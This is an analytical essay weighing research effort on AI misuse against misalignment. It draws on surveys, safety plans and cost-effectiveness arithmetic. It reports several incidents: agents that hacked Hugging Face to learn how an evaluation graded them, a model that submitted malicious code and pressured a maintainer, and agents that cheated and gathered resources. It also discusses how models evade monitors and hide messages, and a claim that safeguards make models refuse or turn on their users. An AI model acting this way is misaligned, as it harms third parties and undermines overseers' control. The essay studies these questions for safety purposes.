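# How AI safety researchers should divide their effort between misuse and misalignment

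## What misuse and misalignment are, and how effort on them is compared

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Researchers commonly sort the worst harms by whose intentions led to them. Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system, such as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen more contagious. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) might be asked to repair a program and break into a stranger's server to get a file it needs. The agent is misaligned because nobody asked for the break-in and the person who set the task would have forbidden it.

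The main fear about misalignment is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot stop or correct. The main fears about misuse are biological and cyber attacks, and the use of AI by a small group to seize power illegitimately. People who want to lower the risk of catastrophe have limited money and researchers, and they disagree about how to divide them between the two problems. The division matters because the two problems seem to call for different work. Safeguards against misuse include trained refusals, content filters and limits on access, while researchers address misalignment by trying to shape and check an AI system's own goals. However, several people have argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is weak, and if they are right, the work may differ less than it seems to.

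### Cases that fit neither definition neatly

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace imagines a man, Bob, deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle if he doesn't. Such systems make money for their owners, but over the long run they gather resources and influence, and their real goal is only for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that they will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems eventually use the universe's resources to make twenty-first-century businesses thrive. This looks like misalignment because it satisfies the systems' own values. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which Grace writes "sounds like misuse".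 The legislators who left the choice to Bob may also have made a mistake.

Strictly, Bob does not intend the harm. He accepts it to get something he wants, so under the definitions above the case is misalignment, combined with a good deal of human recklessness. That classification is less helpful than it looks, because alignment research alone might not prevent the harm. If research produced an equally profitable system with harmless goals, it would save the future in Grace's story, since Bob has no reason to prefer the harmful system. If the harmless system earned him slightly less, it would not save the future unless somebody made him buy it.

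David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, makes a related complaint in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). "Accident" here means roughly what others call misalignment. Krueger thinks the large majority of the risk is "structural", like climate change. He expects developers to deploy AI recklessly, ignoring the harm to everyone else, as happens with any such technology that isn't regulated. He objects to calling the result an accident because that excuses developers who should have known better, including some who did. He thinks "misuse" is also misleading because it suggests that someone intended the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

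Commenters under the post defended a plainer distinction, between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does not. One observed that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone keep assuming somebody will order it to, and that some pair of terms is needed to correct them. Another counted a would-be dictator's failure to align his AI as an accident, because what he wanted makes no difference if he cannot get it. These seem like good replies on the narrow point, and Krueger says he objects more to treating the two terms as a dichotomy than to either term. But the pair still leaves things out. If two countries' AI systems obey their orders in a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, the AI was not misaligned, and neither country necessarily intended that outcome. A budget divided only between "misuse" and "misalignment" may leave out regulation or efforts to slow a race between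 developers.

### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo goes further and asks what would happen if the field dropped the two categories. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) While AI systems are tools, a person has to use them, so it is easy to see who is responsible for the harm. Once they are agents, a person can misuse one by telling it to do something harmful by itself. The agent then has to plan, gather resources and avoid detection, as a misaligned agent would. Ngo argues that in many ways the two will look identical "except for the very first bit", which may not be the right thing to organise a field around.

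His technical argument pairs problems in misalignment with similar problems in misuse. Developers use much of the same apparatus to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse. A deceptively aligned model behaves well for a time and then switches to a very different policy, while a model with a backdoor carries a hidden trigger that somebody planted. Detecting either one means finding the rare inputs that change the model's behaviour. Researchers who worry about misalignment also worry that AI systems could pass each other concealed messages, which is technically the question of whether one AI can give another an input that makes it do something bad. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its trained refusals, is the same problem with a human as the sender.

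Ngo argues that, for governance, "misuse" and "misalignment" each cover threats with little in common. The standard example of misuse is a terrorist using a freely downloadable model to build a bioweapon, but states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so someone worried about states might want more open release, because it helps defenders. Likewise, a misaligned model on a server in the Bahamas poses a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one running throughout a major military.

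Ngo proposes replacing the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" with "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. Most of the time, he says, engineers and policymakers don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and the size of the coalition matters more. People who fear small actors worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about it concentrating in too few hands. Ngo suspects that these fears line up with the two American parties, and he wants a frame that covers both.

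The technical pairs are convincing but limited. The coalition fits less well, because a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible does not seek power, and neither does an agent that breaks into a server to get a file. Some of the simplest defences also operate at the "very first bit". A model can learn to refuse a request for help with a pathogen, but refusal does not help when the harmful goal came from the model's own training, because there is no request to refuse.

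### Why developers still defend against them separately

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, keeps the distinction for this kind of practical reason. It groups risks into four areas by what would reduce them. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes are harms that an AI causes without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks, which are close to what Krueger has in mind, arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The plan sets aside mistakes, because ordinary testing and safety engineering should handle most of them, and structural risks, because they need new norms and institutions that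 a developer cannot supply alone.

The fourfold division is one of many. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the categorisation in this literature "fairly subjective" and lists several alternatives, including one that divides risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Which cases count as misuse also depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user intends *against the wishes of the developer*. If the heads of an AI company used its own model to seize power, that would not count, since the developer would have wanted it. The plainer definition, any harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about, includes this case.

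DeepMind's strategy against misuse is to deny bad actors access to dangerous capabilities. Developers first test whether a model has such capabilities. If it does, they train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use and restrict risky functions to vetted users. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can often remove the refusals with some further training. Then a red team, people who act as attackers, tries to get past these protections.

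The strategy against misalignment starts from what Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. If overseers had all the information the AI had when it produced an output, and always judged that output correctly, they would catch every misaligned output. Humans cannot do this unaided for a system more capable than they are, so the AI has to help. For example, two copies of a model might help a human judge by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. In case the training fails, a further line of defence treats the model as an untrusted insider. Engineers limit its permissions, use other systems to monitor and log its actions, and harden the environment in which it acts.

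The two strategies overlap, as Ngo would expect. Monitoring and access control appear in both, so a researcher who builds monitoring systems is hard to assign to either problem. An adapted misuse red team tests the insider defences by prompting or retraining the model itself to attempt harm. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help smuggle its weights out, and would mainly combine the defences they already have to address this case. Other work clearly belongs to one problem, since vetting customers doesn't change a model's goals and having two models criticise each other's answers doesn't help with a stolen copy.

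Another reason to keep the two apart is that progress on one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Nobody can carry out a plan with an AGI that does not reliably do this, so a catastrophe from misused AGI requires an AGI that is fairly well aligned. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that this tradeoff varies with the technique and the setting, and that some approaches could in principle avoid it. The argument is strongest for powerful agents, since a terrorist who wants only a few correct answers from a chatbot does not need it to be nearly as well aligned.

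### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

If the problems are distinct enough to compare, the usual tool is one that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, sets out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It estimates how much good one more unit of resources would do, whether a dollar or a year of somebody's work, by multiplying:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

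Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort, usually a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. To multiply the three factors, neglectedness has to be defined as the proportional increase in effort that one extra dollar represents, which is a thousand times larger for a field with $1 million than for one with $1 billion.

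The framework is about marginal effort, meaning the next researcher or dollar. A graduate choosing a job or a foundation making a grant can only add to the work already under way. Each addition tends to achieve less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort removes about the same share of the problem, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

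The scores depend heavily on how broadly each problem is defined. A well-chosen narrow problem looks more pressing than the broad one that contains it, as malaria does beside global health. Engineered pandemics might therefore score higher than misalignment while misuse as a whole, which also includes fraud and fake videos, scores lower. The spending and scale figures also have to use the same definition of the problem. If misuse includes cyberattacks, a bank's security budget is arguably spending on misuse, and a fair amount of ordinary product development counts as spending on misalignment if that includes an assistant ignoring its instructions. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and allows for it under tractability, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

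### What 272 experts said about scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity of only those risks on which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

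For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might do by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something that the survey treated as comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe for the risks that bear most on misuse and misalignment were these:

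| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The table appears to favour misuse slightly. The gap between weapons and misalignment is about four points, and the 95% interval for weapons alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't belong to either side because it covers abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or plain failure. Saeri and colleagues grant that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly falls under both this heading and weapons. "Power centralization" includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits as well as seizures of power. The panel's overall concerns also favour misuse. When all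 the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other concern, and misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

The definition of catastrophe probably matters more than any of these gaps. A cyberattack that cost a little over $100 billion counts the same as human extinction, and nothing that happens after 2030 counts at all, so someone who mainly fears an AI takeover in the late 2030s learns little from the 17% figure. The estimates also look high overall, which makes the survey better evidence for the rough order of the risks than for their probabilities. Eighteen of the 24 risks got at least 10% under business as usual, and environmental harm, which had the fewest raters, tied with weapons and cyberattacks at 12% after mitigations. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel consists of risk specialists without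 a forecasting record, and that such people often give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do.

It also included no question about how tractable each risk is. The difference between the columns is not a reliable measure of tractability, because a large fall may only show that a risk started higher, or that the experts had in mind mitigations already under way. In any case, weapons and misalignment fall by nearly the same proportion, a little under half.

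### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much turns on the missing quantity. Risk A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the world spends $900 million a year on it. Risk B has a 4% chance and gets $150 million. A donor has another $10 million to give. With logarithmic returns,

cut in risk = current risk × share removed per doubling × log₂(new spending ÷ old spending)

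Suppose first that each doubling of spending removes 5% of either risk. The donation would raise spending on A from $900 million to $910 million, which is about 0.016 of a doubling, and cut the risk by 10 × 0.05 × 0.016, or about 0.008 percentage points. It would raise spending on B from $150 million to $160 million, which is about 0.093 of a doubling, and cut the risk by 4 × 0.05 × 0.093, or about 0.019 points. The donation therefore reduces risk more than twice as much if it goes to B, although A is the larger risk.

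Now suppose a doubling removes 15% of A and still removes 5% of B. The donation then reduces A by about 0.024 points, which makes A the better choice. B is the better choice if a doubling removes less than roughly 12% of A.

Under the first assumption, A should still get more money than B in total. The best long-run split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in both places. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, that means spending in proportion to the size of the risks, which is 10 to 4. Of the $1,050 million that the two now receive, A should have $750 million and B $300 million. A already has more than $750 million, so the next dollar should go to B. Two people who disagree about "which problem matters more" may be answering different questions, one about the total and one about the next dollar.

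A had to be only about 2.4 times as tractable as B to reverse the result. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, argues that with logarithmic returns, the problems people seriously consider can differ in tractability by up to a hundredfold, so a 2.4-fold gap is small by comparison. Evidence about how much misuse and misalignment differ in tractability is scarce. Another forum post, *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, reports that a search for work comparing the tractability of the two found nothing.

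Logarithmic returns are a guess, suitable when we know little about a problem's structure. A commenter on the hundredfold argument gives the example of funding a COVID vaccine early in the pandemic. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a lot. Spending on safeguards against misuse might likewise achieve little until every developer adopts them. Shah and colleagues point out that if one developer protects its models and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure system.

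## The case for putting misalignment first

The main argument for putting misalignment first is that misuse is the bigger problem only if alignment turns out to be easy. In that case, powerful AI will do what people tell it to, and the remaining danger is that they will tell it to do harm. But if alignment is hard, whoever builds a sufficiently powerful AI will lose control of it, so keeping it away from terrorists and dictators won't help. People can accept this argument even if they think misuse is likely. Some add that nobody could cause human extinction with a weak AI, and that an AI powerful enough to help someone do it would be dangerous even if nobody tried to misuse it.

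### How far the conditional argument goes

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim that alignment is hard. The essay presents the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They expect AI to go quickly from matching people to far surpassing them in every area. They think such a system would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. They write that if researchers build it with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On this view, it matters little whether a responsible company builds it first.

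One can accept a milder version of the premise and still admire today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. But he remains very worried about future systems. Good behaviour from a current chatbot is therefore weak evidence against the conditional argument, which is about much more capable successors.

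The argument is sound as far as it goes, but some arithmetic shows that it proves less than it seems to. Suppose that humanity has to avoid both a misalignment catastrophe, with probability *a*, and a misuse catastrophe, with probability *m*, and that the two are independent. Then

chance of avoiding both = (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Suppose misalignment has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has a 10% chance. Cutting misuse risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.5 points, because half the time misalignment causes a catastrophe anyway. Cutting misalignment risk by one point raises it by 0.9 points, so that reduction is worth 1.8 times as much. If misalignment risk is 95% and misuse risk is still 10%, it is worth 18 times as much, and if the two risks are equal, the reductions are worth the same. The conditional argument adds little for anyone who doesn't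 already think misalignment is very likely to end in catastrophe.

It also leaves out how much it costs to reduce the risk by each percentage point. Someone who puts *a* at 95% presumably thinks alignment is hard, in which case another million dollars may achieve very little. Bensinger and colleagues want "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", which is a different use of the money, and do not conclude that more alignment research would save us. Another objection, from *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk*, is that AI capable of serious deliberate harm will arrive well before AI that is dangerous through misalignment.

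### Models that are aligned most of the time

The conditional argument treats alignment as something that either works or fails. In November 2026 the researcher Rohan Subramani published a discussion of a case in between, *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026). He had put three claims to other AI safety researchers:

1. On the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice, today's AIs try to do a reasonable balance of what their developers and users intend. He gave this about 90%.
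2. This will stay true up to early superintelligences. He gave this about 80%, assuming that the first claim is true.
3. Even if people only ever build AIs like that, the existential risk from misalignment is above 10%, because of what the AIs do on the tiny minority of other inputs. He believed this, but gave himself about a 20% chance of changing his mind within six months.

Together, the first two figures give about a 72% chance that early superintelligences will behave as intended nearly all the time. Subramani thinks this still leaves a large risk.

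Owen Cotton-Barratt rejected the third claim, though he put no probability on it. He thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Rare misbehaviour could still make such AIs more likely, for instance if a mostly aligned model sabotaged the training of its successor. He suggested that the test might be whether rare misbehaviour more than doubles the chance of such AIs, since more than half of the risk would then depend on it. He guessed that it doesn't, but he wasn't confident.

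Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked in response whether the first claim is true of human slaves. The comparison suggests a problem with judging alignment from ordinary tasks, since a slave may do what he is told nearly every day and still want something else entirely.

The first claim also faces a more direct challenge from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to look like they have done well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. It traces this to a jumble of motivations that worked in training, and finds no coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. If that is right, today's models may be less well aligned than Subramani's 90% implies but still lack the kind of goal Cotton-Barratt fears most.

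Subramani's view is a problem for the conditional argument, even though he is worried about misalignment. A criminal or a dictator can use a model that nearly always follows instructions, and that model could still cause a catastrophe by itself. Both risks would then exist together, and preventing misuse would be worth something even though alignment had partly failed. The original division into two cases holds up better on Cotton-Barratt's view. The discussion doesn't settle which of them is right, and Subramani gave his numbers off the top of his head.

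### Who already has a reason to work on misuse

Even if the two risks were the same size, misalignment might deserve any additional effort because fewer people have their own reasons to work on it. A company whose model helps a criminal may lose customers and face lawsuits. Police already pursue fraud and hacking, and governments have long watched for bioterrorism. Until recently, hardly anyone outside AI safety had a reason to prepare for software with goals of its own. Stopping misuse also often means taking sides between people, while everyone has an interest in preventing misaligned AI from causing extinction.

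Aidan O'Gara's forum post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (11 December 2023) concerns a model's ability to keep to its training when someone is trying to trick it. In a debate in the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that many altruists should work on misuse through an API, meaning paid access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. He thought that cybercrime or mass persuasion would need a huge number of queries to do enormous harm, so society would notice in time and restrict access. He was not convinced that AI help makes catastrophic bioterrorism much more likely, though he noted that many people who know more about it disagree. Misuse also threatens the labs' commercial success, which gives them their own reason to prevent it.

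O'Gara replied that he had never called robustness the best choice for any particular person. He wanted it to count as useful safety research, and he expected the field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade, too many for the few research directions then popular. But he didn't think robustness should be "more than 5% or 10%" of what safety-focused researchers produce.

Greenblatt asked for strikingly little, even though he was arguing for the work. However, his figure covers one technique, and much of the work on misuse lies outside it. He thought that preventing the theft of models was very useful, and he wrote in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that his proposals do nothing about models that anyone can download.

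Later evidence on Greenblatt's view of cybercrime is also mixed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and they find enough evidence of this to call for urgent action. They also describe a fierce public reaction to fairly small harms from AI agents in 2026. That is roughly the early warning Greenblatt was counting on, although human criminals did not cause those harms.

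The best reply to the neglectedness argument is that companies also have commercial reasons to work on alignment. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) start from the premise that alignment matters for business as well as for safety, and advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. Customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job, so a company would need to do much of the testing and monitoring that safety researchers do on current models before it could sell them.

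The reply seems right about faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for a fault that stays hidden until a system is powerful enough to exploit it, because a model with such a fault can sell well for years. The same distinction applies to misuse work, however. Fraud produces complaints, while a company could pay for only a small fraction of the damage from an engineered pandemic, so its own losses are a poor guide to how much it should spend on preventing one. Neglectedness is a reason to prefer particular projects on both sides, but I expect it gives little reason to favor misalignment work as a whole.

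### Campos's claim that safeguards cause misalignment

Simeon Campos argues that work on misuse adds to the problem of misalignment. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), posted on 22 November, he discusses an incident in which an AI system in effect told his co-founder, "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that", a version of a line spoken by the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos came to believe that the safeguards against misuse had directly caused the behaviour.

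Campos begins his explanation with the models' resistance to manipulation. He thinks no human could withstand the persistent, sophisticated attempts that they do. Training a model to be this resistant may teach it to treat anything near a forbidden subject as an attack, including an ordinary request from a legitimate user. He writes of "local traumas" and paranoia. Without the psychological terms, his claim is that a model can be well behaved in general but turn against its user, or seek power, when a task comes close to hacking or bioweapons.

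He also doubts that the cyber safeguards achieve much, because sophisticated attackers have got around them. His current best guess is that developers should remove the vast majority of them, including filters that shut an agent down, and make a large effort to help defenders adopt AI. He grants that this would give unskilled attackers more access. For biology, he would keep the classifiers, which are separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but remove the safeguards trained into the model itself.

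He proposes three studies to check this:

- Researchers would write prompts ranging from nearly about hacking to plainly unrelated, and measure how often a model acts against its user at each distance. Campos predicts a steep rise close to the subject. Teams outside the labs could do this.
- Developers would use their private data to estimate what fraction of recent critical cyber incidents came from their models. OpenAI or Anthropic could double its own figure for a rough total. If that came to more than half, Campos would call removing the trained-in cyber safeguards a "no-brainer".
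- Researchers would compare models with weaker and stronger trained-in safeguards, each under content filters ranging from none to very strict. Campos suspects that filters alone may be enough to cause trouble, because a triggered filter ends that copy of the agent.

Until somebody runs these tests, the argument is a hypothesis. We can't tell from one incident what caused it, and a steep rise near hacking could occur because hacking tasks give an agent more opportunity to do something drastic. The second study wouldn't settle much either, because it would count only the attacks that got through, and a high count is compatible with safeguards that work fairly well.

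Campos had described a different trade-off in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (2023). He argued that a lab that mainly fears misuse, and believes itself more ethical than its rivals, has a reason to race to AGI, which leaves less time to understand the models and test them for deception. In 2023 he listed making models robust to jailbreaks among the measures that help with both problems. By 2026 he was questioning how strongly the safety community, himself included, had pushed for reducing misuse. Others have the opposite worry, that better alignment makes AI easier to misuse.

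### The incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 made misalignment less hypothetical. In July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Kapoor and Narayanan recount the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this a "misalignment incident". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then went ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it." This is a clear case of misalignment under the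 definitions used here, because nobody had asked for the attack.

People disagree about how alarming it was. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, present it as part of an escalation that began when agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May. They describe swarms that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that investigated their own mortality. Cybersecurity specialists mostly saw it as a case of companies neglecting basic precautions.

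Kapoor and Narayanan fall between these positions but closer to the specialists. They see the incidents as primarily a security problem, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want more investment in AI control, which means limiting what agents can do whatever their goals are, and they expect the next dollar to do more good there than in alignment. They would fund research into better methods, work to turn existing methods into usable tools, and efforts to get companies to adopt them. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

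Because control is a defence against misaligned AI, their view shifts effort within misalignment work more than it takes effort away from it. It does suggest that an incident can be real misalignment without being evidence for more research on the models' goals. They are reassured that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

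That reassurance may not last. Großmann collects findings on the limits of monitoring. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour, but training a model against them can encourage it to hide what it is doing. Monitoring is also less reliable when agents know they are being watched, and agents can coordinate through hidden messages. Recent audits of monitoring systems already in use found gaps in coverage and ways to evade them. These limits make control harder, which is a reason to put more effort into some form of work on misalignment.

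### Whether alignment can be solved

Even when a problem is large and neglected, spending money on it is a poor choice if nothing can be done about it. Großmann argues that alignment is badly defined, cannot be solved in general, and would not be enough even if it were solved. He says almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, which would make misalignment a label for every failure. He would judge a system against a target set beforehand, but people's values conflict and change, and AI may change them too.

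He bases his claim that alignment is unsolvable partly on results in computer science. For sufficiently general systems, it is undecidable whether a system meets a given alignment standard on every possible input, meaning no procedure can answer correctly in all cases. He adds that near-perfect alignment may fail at scale. An agent that goes badly wrong once in ten million uses would do so 100 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. This supports Subramani's concern about rare misbehaviour.

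Finally, Großmann claims that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. He cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude, in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that nobody had shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

None of this shows that alignment is intractable in the sense that matters to a donor, since more effort can greatly reduce a problem even if nobody can eliminate it. Großmann allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that alignment research has value. The limits he describes also apply to misuse. He cites a proof that, for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the lack of a guarantee counted against alignment research, it would also count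 against safeguards against misuse.

He recommends investing now in reducing harm and making institutions more resilient, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. Some of that spending would help with both misuse and misalignment, since a hospital that keeps its software patched is harder for either a criminal or a runaway agent to break into.

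## The case for putting misuse first

The simplest reason to put misuse first is that AI will probably be able to help people cause a catastrophe before it can cause one by pursuing goals of its own. Some advocates care less about which danger comes first. They fear that a few people will use obedient AI to seize power, or that alignment research will make AI more useful to people with bad intentions.

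### Whether catastrophic misuse comes first

AI improves step by step, and new abilities usually spread from one lab to everyone else. OpenAI stopped users of DALL-E, its image generator, from making pornography or pictures of famous people. When a similar model, Stable Diffusion, became freely available, people promptly used it to make both. If systems just short of AGI spread in the same way, some people will try to do whatever harm those systems make possible. Humanity would have to survive that period before it could face misaligned AGI.

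This changes how to read estimates of misalignment risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks that misaligned AGI has a 15% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, provided that nothing else does so first. If deliberate misuse has a chance *h* of doing so first, the overall risk from misalignment is

0.15 × (1 − h)

If *h* is 10%, the result is 13.5%, which is hardly different. The result falls below 5% only if *h* is more than two thirds, and the order of arrival alone is no reason to believe *h* is that high.

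The earlier misuse also has to be extraordinarily bad to matter in this way. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a strong reason to work on misuse, but the survivors would still have to deal with misaligned AI. If someone told every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, a model would presumably succeed a little before one did it by accident, but a model capable of this would already be close to one that could take over unasked. The timing argument is therefore much stronger for large disasters than for extinction.

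For hacking, there may be little delay between what a criminal could order an AI to do and what an AI might do by itself, because an AI that can break into a network for a criminal could use the same skills for its own goals. Nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to hack Hugging Face. A takeover, however, would require far more than breaking into one company.

Biology probably fits the timing argument better, because a terrorist might need only some correct advice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung review the evidence up to 2025, which is mixed. Preliminary work in 2023 suggested that language models might make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. Two studies in 2024 compared biological attack plans made by people using only the internet with plans made by people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference in viability. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence that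 their newer models were becoming useful for such tasks.

The 2024 results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. They also cover only plans, and carrying out a plan takes laboratory skill and equipment that most would-be attackers cannot get. That obstacle may not last. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that groups of very capable people can already make biological weapons, so an AGI could do so by definition, and that robots might eventually do the laboratory work.

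If misuse comes before misalignment, that is a reason to have safeguards against it ready sooner, but it doesn't make misuse the larger risk. Alignment research may need a longer head start, and anyone who waits until misaligned AI is plainly dangerous may begin too late. Police and health agencies are also already working against the harms of misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that no lab had managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts. Misuse is hard to prevent partly because developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless all at once, and attackers write prompts that make these aims conflict.

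Some people hope that solving misuse would largely solve misalignment too, but their reasoning depends on alignment already being solved. They argue that an AGI that would not do harm even when a cunning adversary ordered it to would be unlikely to do harm by accident. To build such an AGI, developers would have to stop people with bad intentions from directing it, and they would also have to solve the alignment problem by stopping it from doing harm for its own reasons, whoever is giving the orders.

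### Seizing power with obedient AI

Terrorists and hackers may not be the most dangerous people who could misuse AI. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, is more worried about people who already control it. He has explained why in several podcasts, including AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) and a long interview with 80,000 Hours. In the latter he describes three routes to an AI-enabled power grab:

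- In a military coup, the plotters take over an existing military, perhaps through a hidden backdoor in its technology or by persuading it to go along with them.
- With "self-built hard power", they create armed forces of their own and enough economic strength to overthrow the government.
- In autocratisation, someone wins office and then removes the checks on their power, often with broad support from people who are unhappy with the existing system.

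All three have precedents. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won power and removed most of the checks on it. Davidson's example of self-built power is the British Empire, which grew out of the wealth and weapons of the Industrial Revolution.

The precedents are weakest for the countries that lead in AI. Most of the coups happened in countries that were only partly democratic, and Davidson grants that the worst cases of autocratisation did not start in mature democracies like the United States. He expects AI to create new weaknesses in the militaries of such democracies, making the past a poor guide. That is plausible, but it means his case depends mostly on what AI changes.

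Davidson thinks AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. A dictator can't collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself, so he relies on many people, who can refuse his orders or replace him with someone who serves them better. If obedient AI systems did nearly all the useful work in the economy and the military, a dictator would no longer need to care much what those people thought. Davidson adds that industrialisation helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated, free population, and that AI may remove this advantage.

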